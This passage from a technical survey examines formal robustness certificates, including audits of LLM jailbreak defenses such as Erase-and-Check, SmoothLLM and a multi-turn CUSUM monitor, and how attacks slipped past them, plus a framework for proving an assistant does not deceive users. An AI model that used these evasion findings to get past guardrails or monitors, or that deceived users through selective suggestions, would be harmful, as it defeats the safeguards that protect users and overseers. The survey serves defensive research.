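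The theorem assumes that some deletion leaves a bare harmful request for the filter to recognize. These prompts contain no bare request that deletion could isolate. Cutting off the second half, about 198 tokens on average, leaves a first half with the same framing. The theorem still holds trivially if the whole prompt counts as the request P, since Erase-and-Check does at least as well as the filter does on that prompt. But the 92% was the filter's rate on the plain requests in AdvBench, and its rate on these prompts can't be inferred from that.

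SmoothLLM fails for a related reason. A language model, like a human reader, can follow a text in which a tenth of the characters are wrong. If the meaning survives in nearly every copy, α is close to zero for a prompt that works, and the vote returns the undefended model's answer. That explains why SmoothLLM brought no clear improvement, but not why successful attacks on Phi-4 rose from 24 to 38 in 100. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disturbs the wording that triggers a refusal in a model that is already close to complying. They predict that more noise would make this worse, but did not test it. Judging errors may also account for some of the rise, since Robey and colleagues had noticed that several automatic judges count a confused reply to a garbled prompt as a jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues had three people check some of their judge's labels, which reduces this risk but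 doesn't remove it.

### How much the audit shows

The prompts came from public collections, and nobody adapted them to the defenses. This favours the defenses, since an attacker who knows the defense should do at least as well. The choice of models is a bigger problem, because even without a defense, four of the six refused every prompt, so only Phi-4 and Granite had room to improve. The attack success rate on Granite fell by 7 points under one defense and 13 under the other, but neither drop is statistically significant.

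Pratap and colleagues report only one increase as significant, the rise on Phi-4, with a p-value of about 0.03. They ran 30 such tests and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0017.

DeepSeek's increase from 0 to 11 under Erase-and-Check would pass the same test, with a p-value below 0.001. But a filter can only block prompts, not make a model comply with one it would otherwise refuse, so the increase must have another cause, perhaps random variation between runs or a difference in the set-up. If such effects can move one model by 11 points, the 14-point difference on Phi-4 is weak evidence that SmoothLLM does harm. The finding that erasure depth makes no difference is more convincing, because Pratap and colleagues had predicted it and it doesn't depend on comparing separate runs.

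### A monitor with an optimal stopping rule

The audit also covered attacks that spread a request over four messages, each harmless when read alone. The defense was a monitor that scores the conversation after every message. Its designers had not specified how to combine the scores, so Pratap and colleagues used a classical rule called CUSUM, which adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. If every message scores 1 and the threshold is 2, the rule stops the attack at the second message. If the four messages instead score −0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the total never exceeds 0.4, so the rule doesn't stop the attack.

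A theorem shows that CUSUM detects a change about as fast as any rule can for a given rate of false alarms. It assumes that scores are negative on average in ordinary conversations and positive on average once an attack has begun. The theorem is correct, but the attack in the audit never produced the required rise in scores. Of the 6,000 conversations in the audit, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those (12.1%). It also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the other conversations. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms, although some may have been failed attacks that a monitor should flag.

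DeepSeek refused all 100 single prompts, but 75.7% of the four-message attacks succeeded against it. A model's result on one kind of attack is evidently a poor predictor of its result on the other.

### Suffixes that sometimes survive

Since late 2025, researchers have published guarantees for several other sets. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) keeps SmoothLLM but relaxes the condition its guarantee relies on. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak works with probability at most ε after at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Setting ε to zero recovers the original condition, under which changing at least k characters always stops the attack.

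They had good reason to relax it. In tests on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and did not reach zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This curve stays above 1.3% however many characters change, so no value of k satisfies the original condition. At k = 6 the curve is at 4.4%, which allows ε = 0.05. The probability that one copy is safe is then at least 0.93 for a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are enough for a 95% guarantee. By their formula, two are enough, because a tie counts as safe and both copies would have to fail for the attack to succeed.

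The weak point is ε, which is defined for each suffix separately but taken from a curve fitted to an average over many. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives one alteration in twenty, or that one suffix in twenty survives every alteration. In the second case, extra copies don't help against the suffixes that survive, and an attacker would look for those.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not hold for other models and attacks, and they leave changes of meaning to future work. They also assume that the attacker cannot adapt the suffix to the defense's random changes. A defender would have to measure ε again for each new attack, which removes much of the appeal of a proof.

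### Edited tokens

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, assume nothing about how fragile the attack is. Their perturbation set contains every version of a user's prompt that differs from the original in at most R tokens, while the application's own instructions stay fixed. The defense makes many copies of the prompt, hides a random part of each from the model, and takes a vote over the results. If all the edited tokens are hidden in a copy, the edits cannot affect the result for that copy.

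Cheng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to cope with missing words. They report that, with 70% of tokens visible, the model has a certified accuracy of 73.5% against five edits. In tests, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

The certified figures do not follow from the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every edited token. The last step of the proof requires the winning label's lead over the other label, in share of the vote, to exceed 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem gives the threshold as 1 − 2ρ. With 70% of tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single edit, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but it can be at most 1.

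Suppose a model complies whenever it sees one particular token. If each copy shows 70% of the prompt, an attacker who inserts that token gets it into 70% of the copies and wins the vote. A method that uses only vote shares cannot rule out such a model, so it has to hide more than half of the prompt to certify even one edit. With 10% visible, the proof supports at most six edits, whereas Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 34.2% with 10% of the prompt visible, compared with 67.9% with 70% visible.

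The proof also compares prompts position by position, so it covers only replaced tokens. Even a corrected version would not cover the attack in its usual form, which adds tokens as a suffix. The drop in GCG's success rate is still a real test result, but it is uncertified.

### Distances between embeddings

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it processes the text, so a certificate can use an L∞ ball again. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) lets every number in every embedding move by up to δ and applies interval bounds to a classifier that reads a text one token at a time.

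The classifier keeps a running state. At each step it multiplies the old state by a matrix A and adds a contribution from the new token. ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. Uncertainty about earlier tokens grows with each step if ‖A‖ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Two small classifiers of toxic comments had ‖A‖ values of 0.999 and 1.091. The first was trained with a penalty to keep ‖A‖ below 1. After 64 tokens, the bound on the uncertainty is about 62 times the contribution of a single token for the first classifier and nearly 2,900 times for the second. At δ = 0.0001, interval bounds certified 59% of examples for the first and 41% for the second.

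Thapliyal compared this δ with the distances between real words and found it well below the average effect of dropping one letter. The ball around a comment may therefore contain no other text, much as the small L2 ball around an ImageNet photograph contained no uniformly brightened version of the file.

The proof covers only the toy classifier, not the more complex network in Thapliyal's actual jailbreak detector. The detector caught every attack in a fixed set of six types. But when an attacker replaced tokens one at a time to lower the detector's score, 93% of direct harmful requests got past it, and all of them did when the attacker could see the network's weights. No harmful requests wrapped in longer templates got past it in either test.

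Thapliyal found that a plain linear classifier, applied to the average embedding of the prompt, detected harmful prompts at least as well. This classifier is also easy to certify, although Thapliyal claims that it cannot provide a certificate, because the formula for linear scores in the section on norms gives its exact worst case. The certificate would be just as hard to interpret, since its ball might also contain no other text.

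### A bound on the average miss rate

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) certifies a guardrail without using a perturbation set. The guardrail is a general-purpose language model instructed to block or allow each input. The method searches for instructions that let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit. With at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration examples, the miss rate on new inputs from the same distribution is guaranteed to stay below that limit.

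Suppose the defender compares 20 candidate instructions and wants to certify a miss rate of at most 10%. Dividing the allowed 10% chance of error among the candidates leaves 0.5% for each. If a candidate misses none of m attacks, 0.9ᵐ must be at most 0.005 to certify it, so 51 attacks are enough. To certify a miss rate of at most 1%, the defender would need 528.

In tests on prompt injection, no certified prompt exceeded its limit on the miss rate when tried on new examples. Guardrails certified at stricter limits blocked more harmless inputs. On one dataset, a guardrail certified at 30% missed 18% of attacks and allowed 89% of harmless inputs, while one certified at 10% missed 1% and allowed 78%. The simpler of the two search methods found no prompt it could certify in 4 of 12 settings.

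The guarantee covers only an average, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Even if the attempts were random, an attacker who made ten of them, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee excludes adaptive attackers and no longer holds if the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model changes. In their tests of repeated attempts, a guardrail certified at 10% missed no more than 7% of attacks even when the attacker had 100 tries at each, while the miss rate for two guardrails from ordinary prompt optimizers reached 80%. The certificate does not guarantee that result, so a different attack could produce a much higher miss rate without making the certificate false.

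## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of the six cases had a theorem and an unproved assumption linking that theorem to the real task. The theorem failed to hold for the running system in only one case.

| Case | Property proved | Set | Assumption that failed | Theorem true of the running system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Attack and GhostCert | The label of the received image stays the same | L2 or L∞ ball around that image | The original lies inside the ball | Yes |
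| Redrawn digits | The label stays the same | L∞ ball of radius 0.4 | No change in the ball alters the true class | Yes |
| Eyeglass frames and stickers | The smoothed label stays the same | L2 ball | Attackers make only changes with a small L2 norm | Yes |
| Rounding | The label stays the same in exact arithmetic | L2 or L∞ ball | The program computes what the proof assumes | No |
| Aircraft networks | A single advisory meets a condition | Ten regions of flight situations | Correct single advisories add up to a safe flight | Yes |
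| Jailbreaks | Erase-and-Check flags altered requests at least as often as its filter flags the originals | Harmful requests with up to d added tokens | The attack contains a plain request that the filter recognizes | Yes |

The "yes" entries leave aside rounding, which affects these programs too, and the small chance of sampling error in smoothing.

### Four gaps

In three of the cases, the attack lay outside the perturbation set. A defender can look for this gap before any attack exists by comparing the set with the threat model. For example, a defender can tell that an L2 ball of radius 0.5 excludes printed eyeglass frames without having to make them.

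The redrawn digits stayed inside the perturbation set, but their correct labels changed. This limits how far a defender can enlarge the set to catch more attacks. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.3 to 0.4 was enough for people to read most of the handmade digits differently. A better distance measure would ease the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that one that removed it everywhere would amount to a perfect classifier.

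In the rounding case, the program did not match the model of it used in the proof. Choosing another perturbation set does not help, because the violations occur inside whatever set the defender certifies. But this is the only gap in which an attack contradicts the certificate itself, so a tester can prove that something is wrong by finding two inputs in one certified set that receive different labels.

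The property checked for the aircraft networks was right for single advisories, but safety depends on whole flights. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) describes a starker example of proving the wrong property. Someone can use an authentic, unaltered photograph of one event to support a false claim about another, and every robustness certificate for the photograph remains true. A fact-checker needs a property that relates the claim, the evidence and the context, but current certification tools do not accept such a relation as input.

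A single case can have several gaps. The formal version of property 6 covered far fewer flight situations than its description in words, so the first turn in the unsafe flight was also outside the set. SmoothLLM's theorem depends on how the model behaves as well as on what the attacker adds.

### The case for Lp certificates

Mangal and colleagues concede that the practical impact of this research is unclear. Companies deploy models that are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and few use certified defenses. They still defend Lp certificates, partly because other kinds of robustness build on them. They cite studies that link Lp robustness to better handling of unfamiliar inputs, better transfer to new tasks and predictions that are easier to interpret. They also argue that a change that means nothing to a person should not affect a model's answer, so a model with adversarial examples must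 rely on something it should ignore. That makes robustness necessary for sound reasoning but not sufficient. The certified digit classifier, for example, may have relied on the number of bright pixels.

Their other main argument is that certificates end the contest between attackers and defenders for perturbations inside the ball. They state this as two theorems, one for evaluation and one for use.

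The evaluation theorem shows that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. If a model has a certified accuracy of 60% at radius ε, no attacker who changes inputs by at most ε can push its expected accuracy below 60%, leaving aside the sampling error of the test set. The theorem assumes that natural inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the true class stays the same within ε of every natural input. Mangal and colleagues call these assumptions mild and note that standard datasets meet the separation requirement in practice.

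But separation only guarantees that some labelling rule stays constant in every ball, not that human judgement follows that rule. Two test digits can be far apart and still have images between them that people read differently from the nearer digit. The second assumption is therefore that the right answer never changes inside the set, and the redrawn digits show that it fails on MNIST at radius 0.4.

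Under the theorem for use, if a system abstains whenever it cannot certify an input, any input it does answer "is not an adversarial example". The proof uses the reverse reading from the first section, so it assumes that the attacker moved the input by at most ε. The Shadow Attack moved its images farther, so its certified wrong labels do not refute the theorem.

Certifying inputs during use also has to be fast. Mangal and colleagues favour networks with a known Lipschitz constant, because the defender can compute the constant in advance and then make only a quick comparison for each input. They cite a proof that, for well-separated data, some function is accurate, robust and exactly certifiable in this way, though training may not find it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a retrospective on ten years of such networks, still presents them as a way to avoid both the heavy computation of exact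 verification and the merely probabilistic guarantees of smoothing. The software that certifies these networks can still be incorrect, and the certifier in which Tobler and colleagues found three flaws was of this type.

### The charge of false security

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their theorem that a certificate does not show whether somebody has attacked the input is compatible with the theorem about abstaining systems, although the two seem to conflict. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within the certified norm and radius, and Mangal and colleagues assume such an attacker. The two groups disagree about how useful that assumption is and about what people will infer from words such as "certified" and "guarantee".

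Cullen and colleagues fear that a company will trust the guarantee, see no need for other protection and stop improving its model. They agree that even a partial guarantee can make a model safer, but expect complacency to cancel the benefit. They present no user survey and no incident in which this happened. The abstracts quoted earlier show that researchers sometimes overstate their guarantees, but not that anybody has acted on the overstatement. Few certified defenses are in use, so there has been little opportunity to observe either the benefit or the harm. Their prediction is plausible, and they call for research on how the wording affects users' expectations.

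Their recommendations are more concrete:

- Give certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and use them as one input to a wider assessment of risk.
- Compare methods on computing time, memory and how well the work runs in parallel. VNN-COMP offers an example, though it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods.
- Explain what a radius means for the data at hand. A ball of radius 2 might contain every other image in a dataset or none of them.
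- Certify against the attacker's norm, cover several norms where possible, and develop sets that are not based on Lp norms.
- Extend certification beyond classifiers.
- Publish code that others can audit. They cite OpenDP, an open project for privacy software with a rigorous process for checking both code and proofs.

These recommendations would address much of what went wrong in the six cases. Auditing code would help with rounding and programming errors, and choosing the perturbation set based on the attacker would help with stickers. The recommendations do not include a test for whether the true class changes inside the set.

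They are less convincing when they advise defenders to treat the absence of a certificate as the only reliable information to act on. About 30% of the ImageNet images in Zargarbashi and colleagues' test had no certificate at a radius of 0.14, although nobody had attacked them. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check an image, but weak evidence of an attack.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) is an example of more careful reporting. Its certificates use the L2 norm, but its attackers may change each feature in a set by up to 0.05. The paper gives certified accuracy at the standard L2 radius of 0.05 and at the larger radius needed to cover every permitted attack, and it warns against extrapolating its attack tests beyond the L2 ball.

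### Real malware and abstract changes

Experiments are needed to tell whether Lp robustness supports other kinds of robustness. The best evidence that it does comes from malware detection. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested four detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector represents a file as a list of features, such as whether a certain kind of object is present.

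An abstract attack changes these features directly, with a penalty equal to the squared L2 length of the change. For yes-or-no features, which three of the detectors use, the penalty is the number of changed features. Some of the resulting feature lists may not correspond to any working file. EvadeML, a real attack, instead alters actual files and runs each one in an isolated environment to check that it is still malicious.

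Tong and colleagues repeatedly attacked each detector and retrained it on the results. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files each detector still caught when EvadeML altered them.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on abstract changes | Same, with essential features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
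| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

The abstract changes helped a lot, but they left large gaps in the two detectors that look at a file's structure. To close these gaps, Tong and colleagues identified features that an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. Eight of SL2013's 6,087 features are of this kind. Forbidding changes to these features shrank the perturbation set, yet the retrained detectors became more robust, probably because they no longer had to withstand changes that would break the malware and so could keep relying on those features.

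Training on abstract changes also protected against other attacks better than training on real attacks did. Against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, most of the detectors trained on EvadeML caught none of the files, while those trained on abstract changes with essential features fixed caught all of them. The detectors trained with essential features fixed stayed more robust even when an attack hid those features.

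For the yes-or-no version of PDFRate, weakness against abstract changes was a useful warning about real attacks. The abstract attack kept finding ways past the classifier until it had been retrained several times. The classifier withstood EvadeML without any retraining, which on its own would suggest that Lp robustness is not a minimal requirement. But another real attack, which makes malicious files resemble harmless ones, did get some files past it.

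None of these detectors had a certificate, and none was a deep network. By contrast, Wu and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, found that Lp defenses failed against eyeglass frames. The difference may be that the number of changed features roughly measures a malware author's effort, while the size of a change in pixel values doesn't measure the effort of printing a pair of frames.

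### Attacks that the defender did not expect

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how far robustness carries over between attacks on photographs. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes to resist one kind of attack, then tested them on six others: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, fog, snow and a striped texture. They optimized the details of the fog and snow to mislead the network.

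Each model was scored against each attack at six strengths. A score of 50 means the model was half as accurate under an attack as the best models trained against that attack. The next table gives some of the results, with radii in units of 1/255, so an L2 radius of 2,400 equals about 9.4 on the scale used for earlier radii.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L∞ score | L2 score | Mean score, six other attacks |
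|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, radius 150 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| L2, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Moderate L∞ training tripled the mean score on the other attacks, and L2 training did even better. Even a small L2 radius of 150, or about 0.6 on the earlier scale, nearly doubled the mean score with almost no loss of accuracy. This supports Mangal and colleagues. But raising the L∞ radius from 4 to 16 increased the L∞ score by 17 points while lowering the mean on the other attacks by about 5. Someone who looked only at the L∞ score would choose the model that is worse on average against the other attacks. Cullen and colleagues worry about this kind of misreading.

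Training against L∞ and L2 changes together took twice as much computation and raised the best mean only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple alterations and uses no attacks, raised another network's mean from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

Training against one kind of change can also make a model less resistant to another, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found for elastic warping. Tramèr and Boneh proved that L∞ noise and small shifts conflict in their task with one strong feature and many weak ones. A model that relies on the strong feature withstands noise, but a shift of up to three pixels can move that feature to any of 49 positions. Ignoring all those positions protects a model from the shifts but leaves it only the weak features, which makes it vulnerable to noise. This fits Engstrom and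 colleagues' finding that L∞ training on MNIST made a network more vulnerable to rotations and shifts.

All of these models were trained against attacks and had no certificates. Jiang and colleagues propose a certified equivalent that combines a model's certified robustness to rotation, shifts, scaling, shear, contrast, brightness and patches. Their L2 model got no certificates for rotation combined with shear, which suggests that certificates transfer even less predictably than robustness from training against attacks.

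### Learning a perturbation set from examples

Nobody can write down a formula for all the ways in which fog changes a photograph, but it is easy to collect photographs with and without fog. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, used such pairs to build a perturbation set as follows:

1. They collected pairs of original and altered images. For CIFAR-10, each photograph came with 12 altered versions, including blur, snow, fog and heavy compression.
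2. They trained two networks together. The encoder looks at both images and summarizes the change as a list of numbers z, called a latent code. The generator g receives the original x and the code z and tries to reproduce the altered image. Training also keeps the codes, after rescaling, close to a bell curve around zero.
3. They encoded pairs that they had held back from training, and used the length of the longest code as the radius ε. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, ε was 28.
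4. They defined the perturbation set as every image that the generator can produce from a code in this ball:

**S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.**

This case still uses an Lp ball, but the ball limits the latent code instead of the pixels. Many codes with small norms represent mild blur or compression, and those with larger norms represent snow or frost.

Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing almost unchanged to certify a classifier over this set. They drew random codes from a Gaussian distribution, generated an altered image from each, classified the images and took a vote. The generator and the classifier together form one larger classifier with z as its input, so the proof by Cohen and colleagues applies to z, and the radius from their formula is a length in the latent space.

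The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results. A quarter of the real corruptions had codes shorter than 2.7, half shorter than 3.9, and three-quarters shorter than 10.2. The column for new corruptions covers three kinds that were not in the training pairs.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, corrupted | Accuracy, new corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
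|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The certified accuracy of 86.7% in the last row may be a misprint. It equals the accuracy on unaltered images, so every correct prediction would be certified at a radius of 2.7, and more than half would no longer be certified at 3.9. Some of the zeros follow from the method, because 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 3.2σ. The 39.4% is still meaningful, because it means that for about two images in five, the label provably stays correct over a ball large enough to include half of the real corruptions, mainly blur and compression.

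Wong and Kolter also applied the method to about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting. The network had to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. It labeled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied lighting, and 12.4% were certified correct over a ball that holds half of the lighting changes.

In tests without certificates, training on L∞ changes also helped against blur and snow, but much less than training on the learned set, especially for larger changes. When an attacker could search all codes with norm up to 3.9, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 17.8% accuracy, one trained on L∞ changes kept 50.7%, and one trained on the learned set kept 66.1%. With a limit of 10.2, the accuracies fell to 10.1%, 23.6% and 55.6%.

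### What the guarantee now depends on

A certificate over a learned set covers the images that the generator can produce, so it covers a real foggy photograph only if the generator can reproduce it. Wong and Kolter's corresponding requirement, the "necessary subset" property, is that the set must contain a close approximation of every real altered image. They prove that sufficiently good training achieves this, with an error that depends on how good the training is.

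On CIFAR-10, the average error was 0.005. If this is the mean squared error for pixel values from 0 to 1, as the paper's definitions suggest, the nearest generated image typically differs from the real one by about 18/255 per colour value, more than twice the usual L∞ radius of 8/255. The certificate holds for the generated image, but the real one could still get a different label. To cover the real image too, the defender would need another certificate for the pixels around every generated image.

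Exact verification has the same limitation. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) joins the generator to the classifier and verifies the combined network, which removes the sampling error of smoothing. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a benchmark of this kind for sheared MNIST digits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates when such a set is realistic. If the training loss is low enough, the real image lies, with high probability, within a small distance β of something the generator can produce, but the verification does not cover that remaining distance.

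The generator can also produce images that don't correspond to any real change. Wong and Kolter chose a large radius on purpose, because a set that omits real changes understates the threat. Their theory does not limit how far a generated image may stray from real changes, since an error that is tiny on average can be huge for a few codes. At the full radius for lighting, the attacks began to cast dark shadows that obscured objects. If a shadow hides an object completely, a certificate for the original label has the same fault as the certificate for the redrawn digits.

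A learned set is also harder to use on received images. Reading a certificate in reverse requires that whenever the altered image is in the set around the original, the original is also in the set around the altered image. A generator trained to add fog may be unable to remove it, so a certificate for a foggy photograph may not cover the clear original. For lighting, Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of photographs of the same scene, so the generator at least learns changes in both directions.

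The training pairs came from ordinary corruptions and lighting changes, not from attackers. A generator trained only on blur, weather and compression is unlikely to produce a printed sticker, so a defender who wants to cover stickers has to collect examples of them first. An attacker can then look for a kind of change that nobody has collected.

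## What a formal guarantee of alignment would have to cover

A learned perturbation set still describes only changes to an input. Alignment, the property that an AI system does what its developers and users intend, also depends on what happens after the system produces an output. Financial advice that helps one person can ruin another, so a proof that the advice is harmless needs a description of the people who receive it. The choice of that description determines what the proof leaves out, just as the choice of S(x) does for a classifier.

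### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave several proposals for such proofs a common name. A Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

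The AI can remain a black box because the verifier may check each output before it takes effect. Advocates call this checkpoint a gatekeeper.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if implemented successfully. The table shows the ends of each scale and one level in between.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
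| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 8: a search that can state how much it has not yet covered | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

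They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. An exact certificate for an image classifier would reach level 9, a sound bound on failure. The property it certifies is hand-written and limited in scope, which is level 3 on the specification scale. The same proof can have two world-model levels, depending on how one reads it. The mathematical claim that the label is the same everywhere in S(x) holds in every possible world, so it is at level 5. The security claim that an attacker cannot change the label relies on the unwritten assumption that attackers stay inside S(x), so it is at level 0.

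### What takes the place of the perturbation set

In this framework, two components together replace the norm and radius. The specification defines the situations in which the property must hold, and for how long. The world model defines what may happen after each output. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a language model translates programs from C to Rust. The world model there consists of the permitted program inputs and a threat model, which for a robustness certificate is usually stated only in the surrounding text.

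People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build an accurate, easily interpreted model of human behaviour. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to prove safety for every behaviour in the set.

A formal guarantee of alignment would have to specify which human behavior it covers, and this involves the same trade-off as choosing a perturbation set. For a self-driving car, if the set includes everything other drivers could do, one of them can always ram the car, so no way of driving is provably safe. If the set includes only lawful driving, a proof may be possible, but it wouldn't cover the drivers who are most likely to cause a crash.

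The definition requires a world model that includes every relevant future effect and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much. Wong and Kolter's "necessary subset" property is a similar requirement for a learned set of image changes. They could measure the error on held-out photographs, but nobody has a held-out sample of everything an advanced AI system might cause.

The framework improves on robustness certificates in one respect, because it includes a plan for cases outside the set. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over and meets a smaller set of core safety rules.

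### Doubt about the world model

A world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect that. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a proof shows that the chance of failure at each step is at most ε, given no earlier failure, then the chance of no failure over n steps is at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 90.5% for 100 steps but only 36.8% for 1,000. To keep it at 99% for 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001. A proof that is valid within its model can therefore give a weak guarantee if the system acts for a long time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

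The formula requires the error bound ε to hold at every step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε only limits the overall probability of an error at each step, the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of no errors is 1 − nε, which reaches zero at 1,000 steps in this example. The larger difficulty is establishing ε, because past data can show how often a model was wrong in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the situations in which it is wrong. The guardrail certificates of Jawad and colleagues had the same limitation, since they bounded a miss rate for one fixed mix of attacks.

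### An assistant that does not deceive its user

"The assistant does not deceive its user" is a natural candidate for an alignment guarantee. Written as a limit on violations, it could take this form:

**for every c in C and every u in U, Pr[D(τ) = 1] ≤ δ.**

C is a set of situations, and U is a set of ways users may behave. The transcript τ records the assistant's conversation with user u in situation c. D(τ) is 1 if the transcript contains deception and 0 otherwise, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of deception. C and U together replace S(x), and D replaces the requirement that the label stay the same.

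A very small version of the guarantee can be proved. Suppose an assistant helps used-car buyers, and each car has an inspection report that marks 20 items "pass" or "fail". The buyer chooses an item from a menu, and the assistant reads the report and answers "yes, it passed" or "no, it failed". It always gives the same answer to the same input and starts afresh after each question. Let D be 1 if any answer contradicts the report. With 2²⁰ possible reports and 20 questions, there are 20,971,520 cases, which a computer can try in about 58 hours at 100 answers per second. If it finds no contradiction, δ is zero for every report and any number of questions.

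All four gaps from the previous section remain. A buyer who could type freely might ask, "Is there anything I should worry about?", which is not on the menu and so lies outside C. A seller might use a note in the report to tell the assistant what to say. Extending C to free text would require covering every possible wording, which is the same problem as with jailbreak certificates.

The right answer can also change inside C. Suppose item 7 is the brakes and item 12 is a test for leaking brake fluid. If both items passed, "yes" is an honest answer to a question about the brakes. If item 12 failed, a mechanic would say, "Yes, but there is a leak." The formal property still requires a plain "yes", just as the certificate for a handwritten 3 still required "3" after new strokes turned it into an 8.

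The company may also run a different program from the one it tested. It might switch to 16-bit arithmetic, process several buyers' questions together, or install an updated model. The first two changes can alter rounding, which can change the model's answer when its top two choices were nearly tied. The old proof doesn't apply to an updated model.

Finally, a conversation may be dishonest even if every answer is correct. If the company lets the assistant suggest the next question, it might suggest only items that passed. The buyer would then hear only true answers and never learn about the leak. The risk of a false answer also grows with the length of the conversation. If each answer has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, the guarantee only limits the chance of at least one false answer in 50 to 5%.

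### Better definitions of deception

The definition could set D to 1 if the conversation leaves the buyer more confident of something false. This covers the leak and the selective suggestions, but it requires a model of how buyers interpret what they read. Every assistant that speaks breaks the rule if U includes buyers who might misunderstand any sentence, but limiting U to careful readers excludes the people who are easiest to deceive from the guarantee.

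An assistant that never answers would satisfy either definition, much as a classifier that always gives the same label can be certified robust at every input. The specification therefore also has to require useful answers, which means someone has to define "useful".

Another option is to forbid the assistant from saying anything it believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a similar rule about harmful advice requires a reliable way to extract an AI system's beliefs, which is difficult when the system is a black box. They say a rule against lying raises similar issues.

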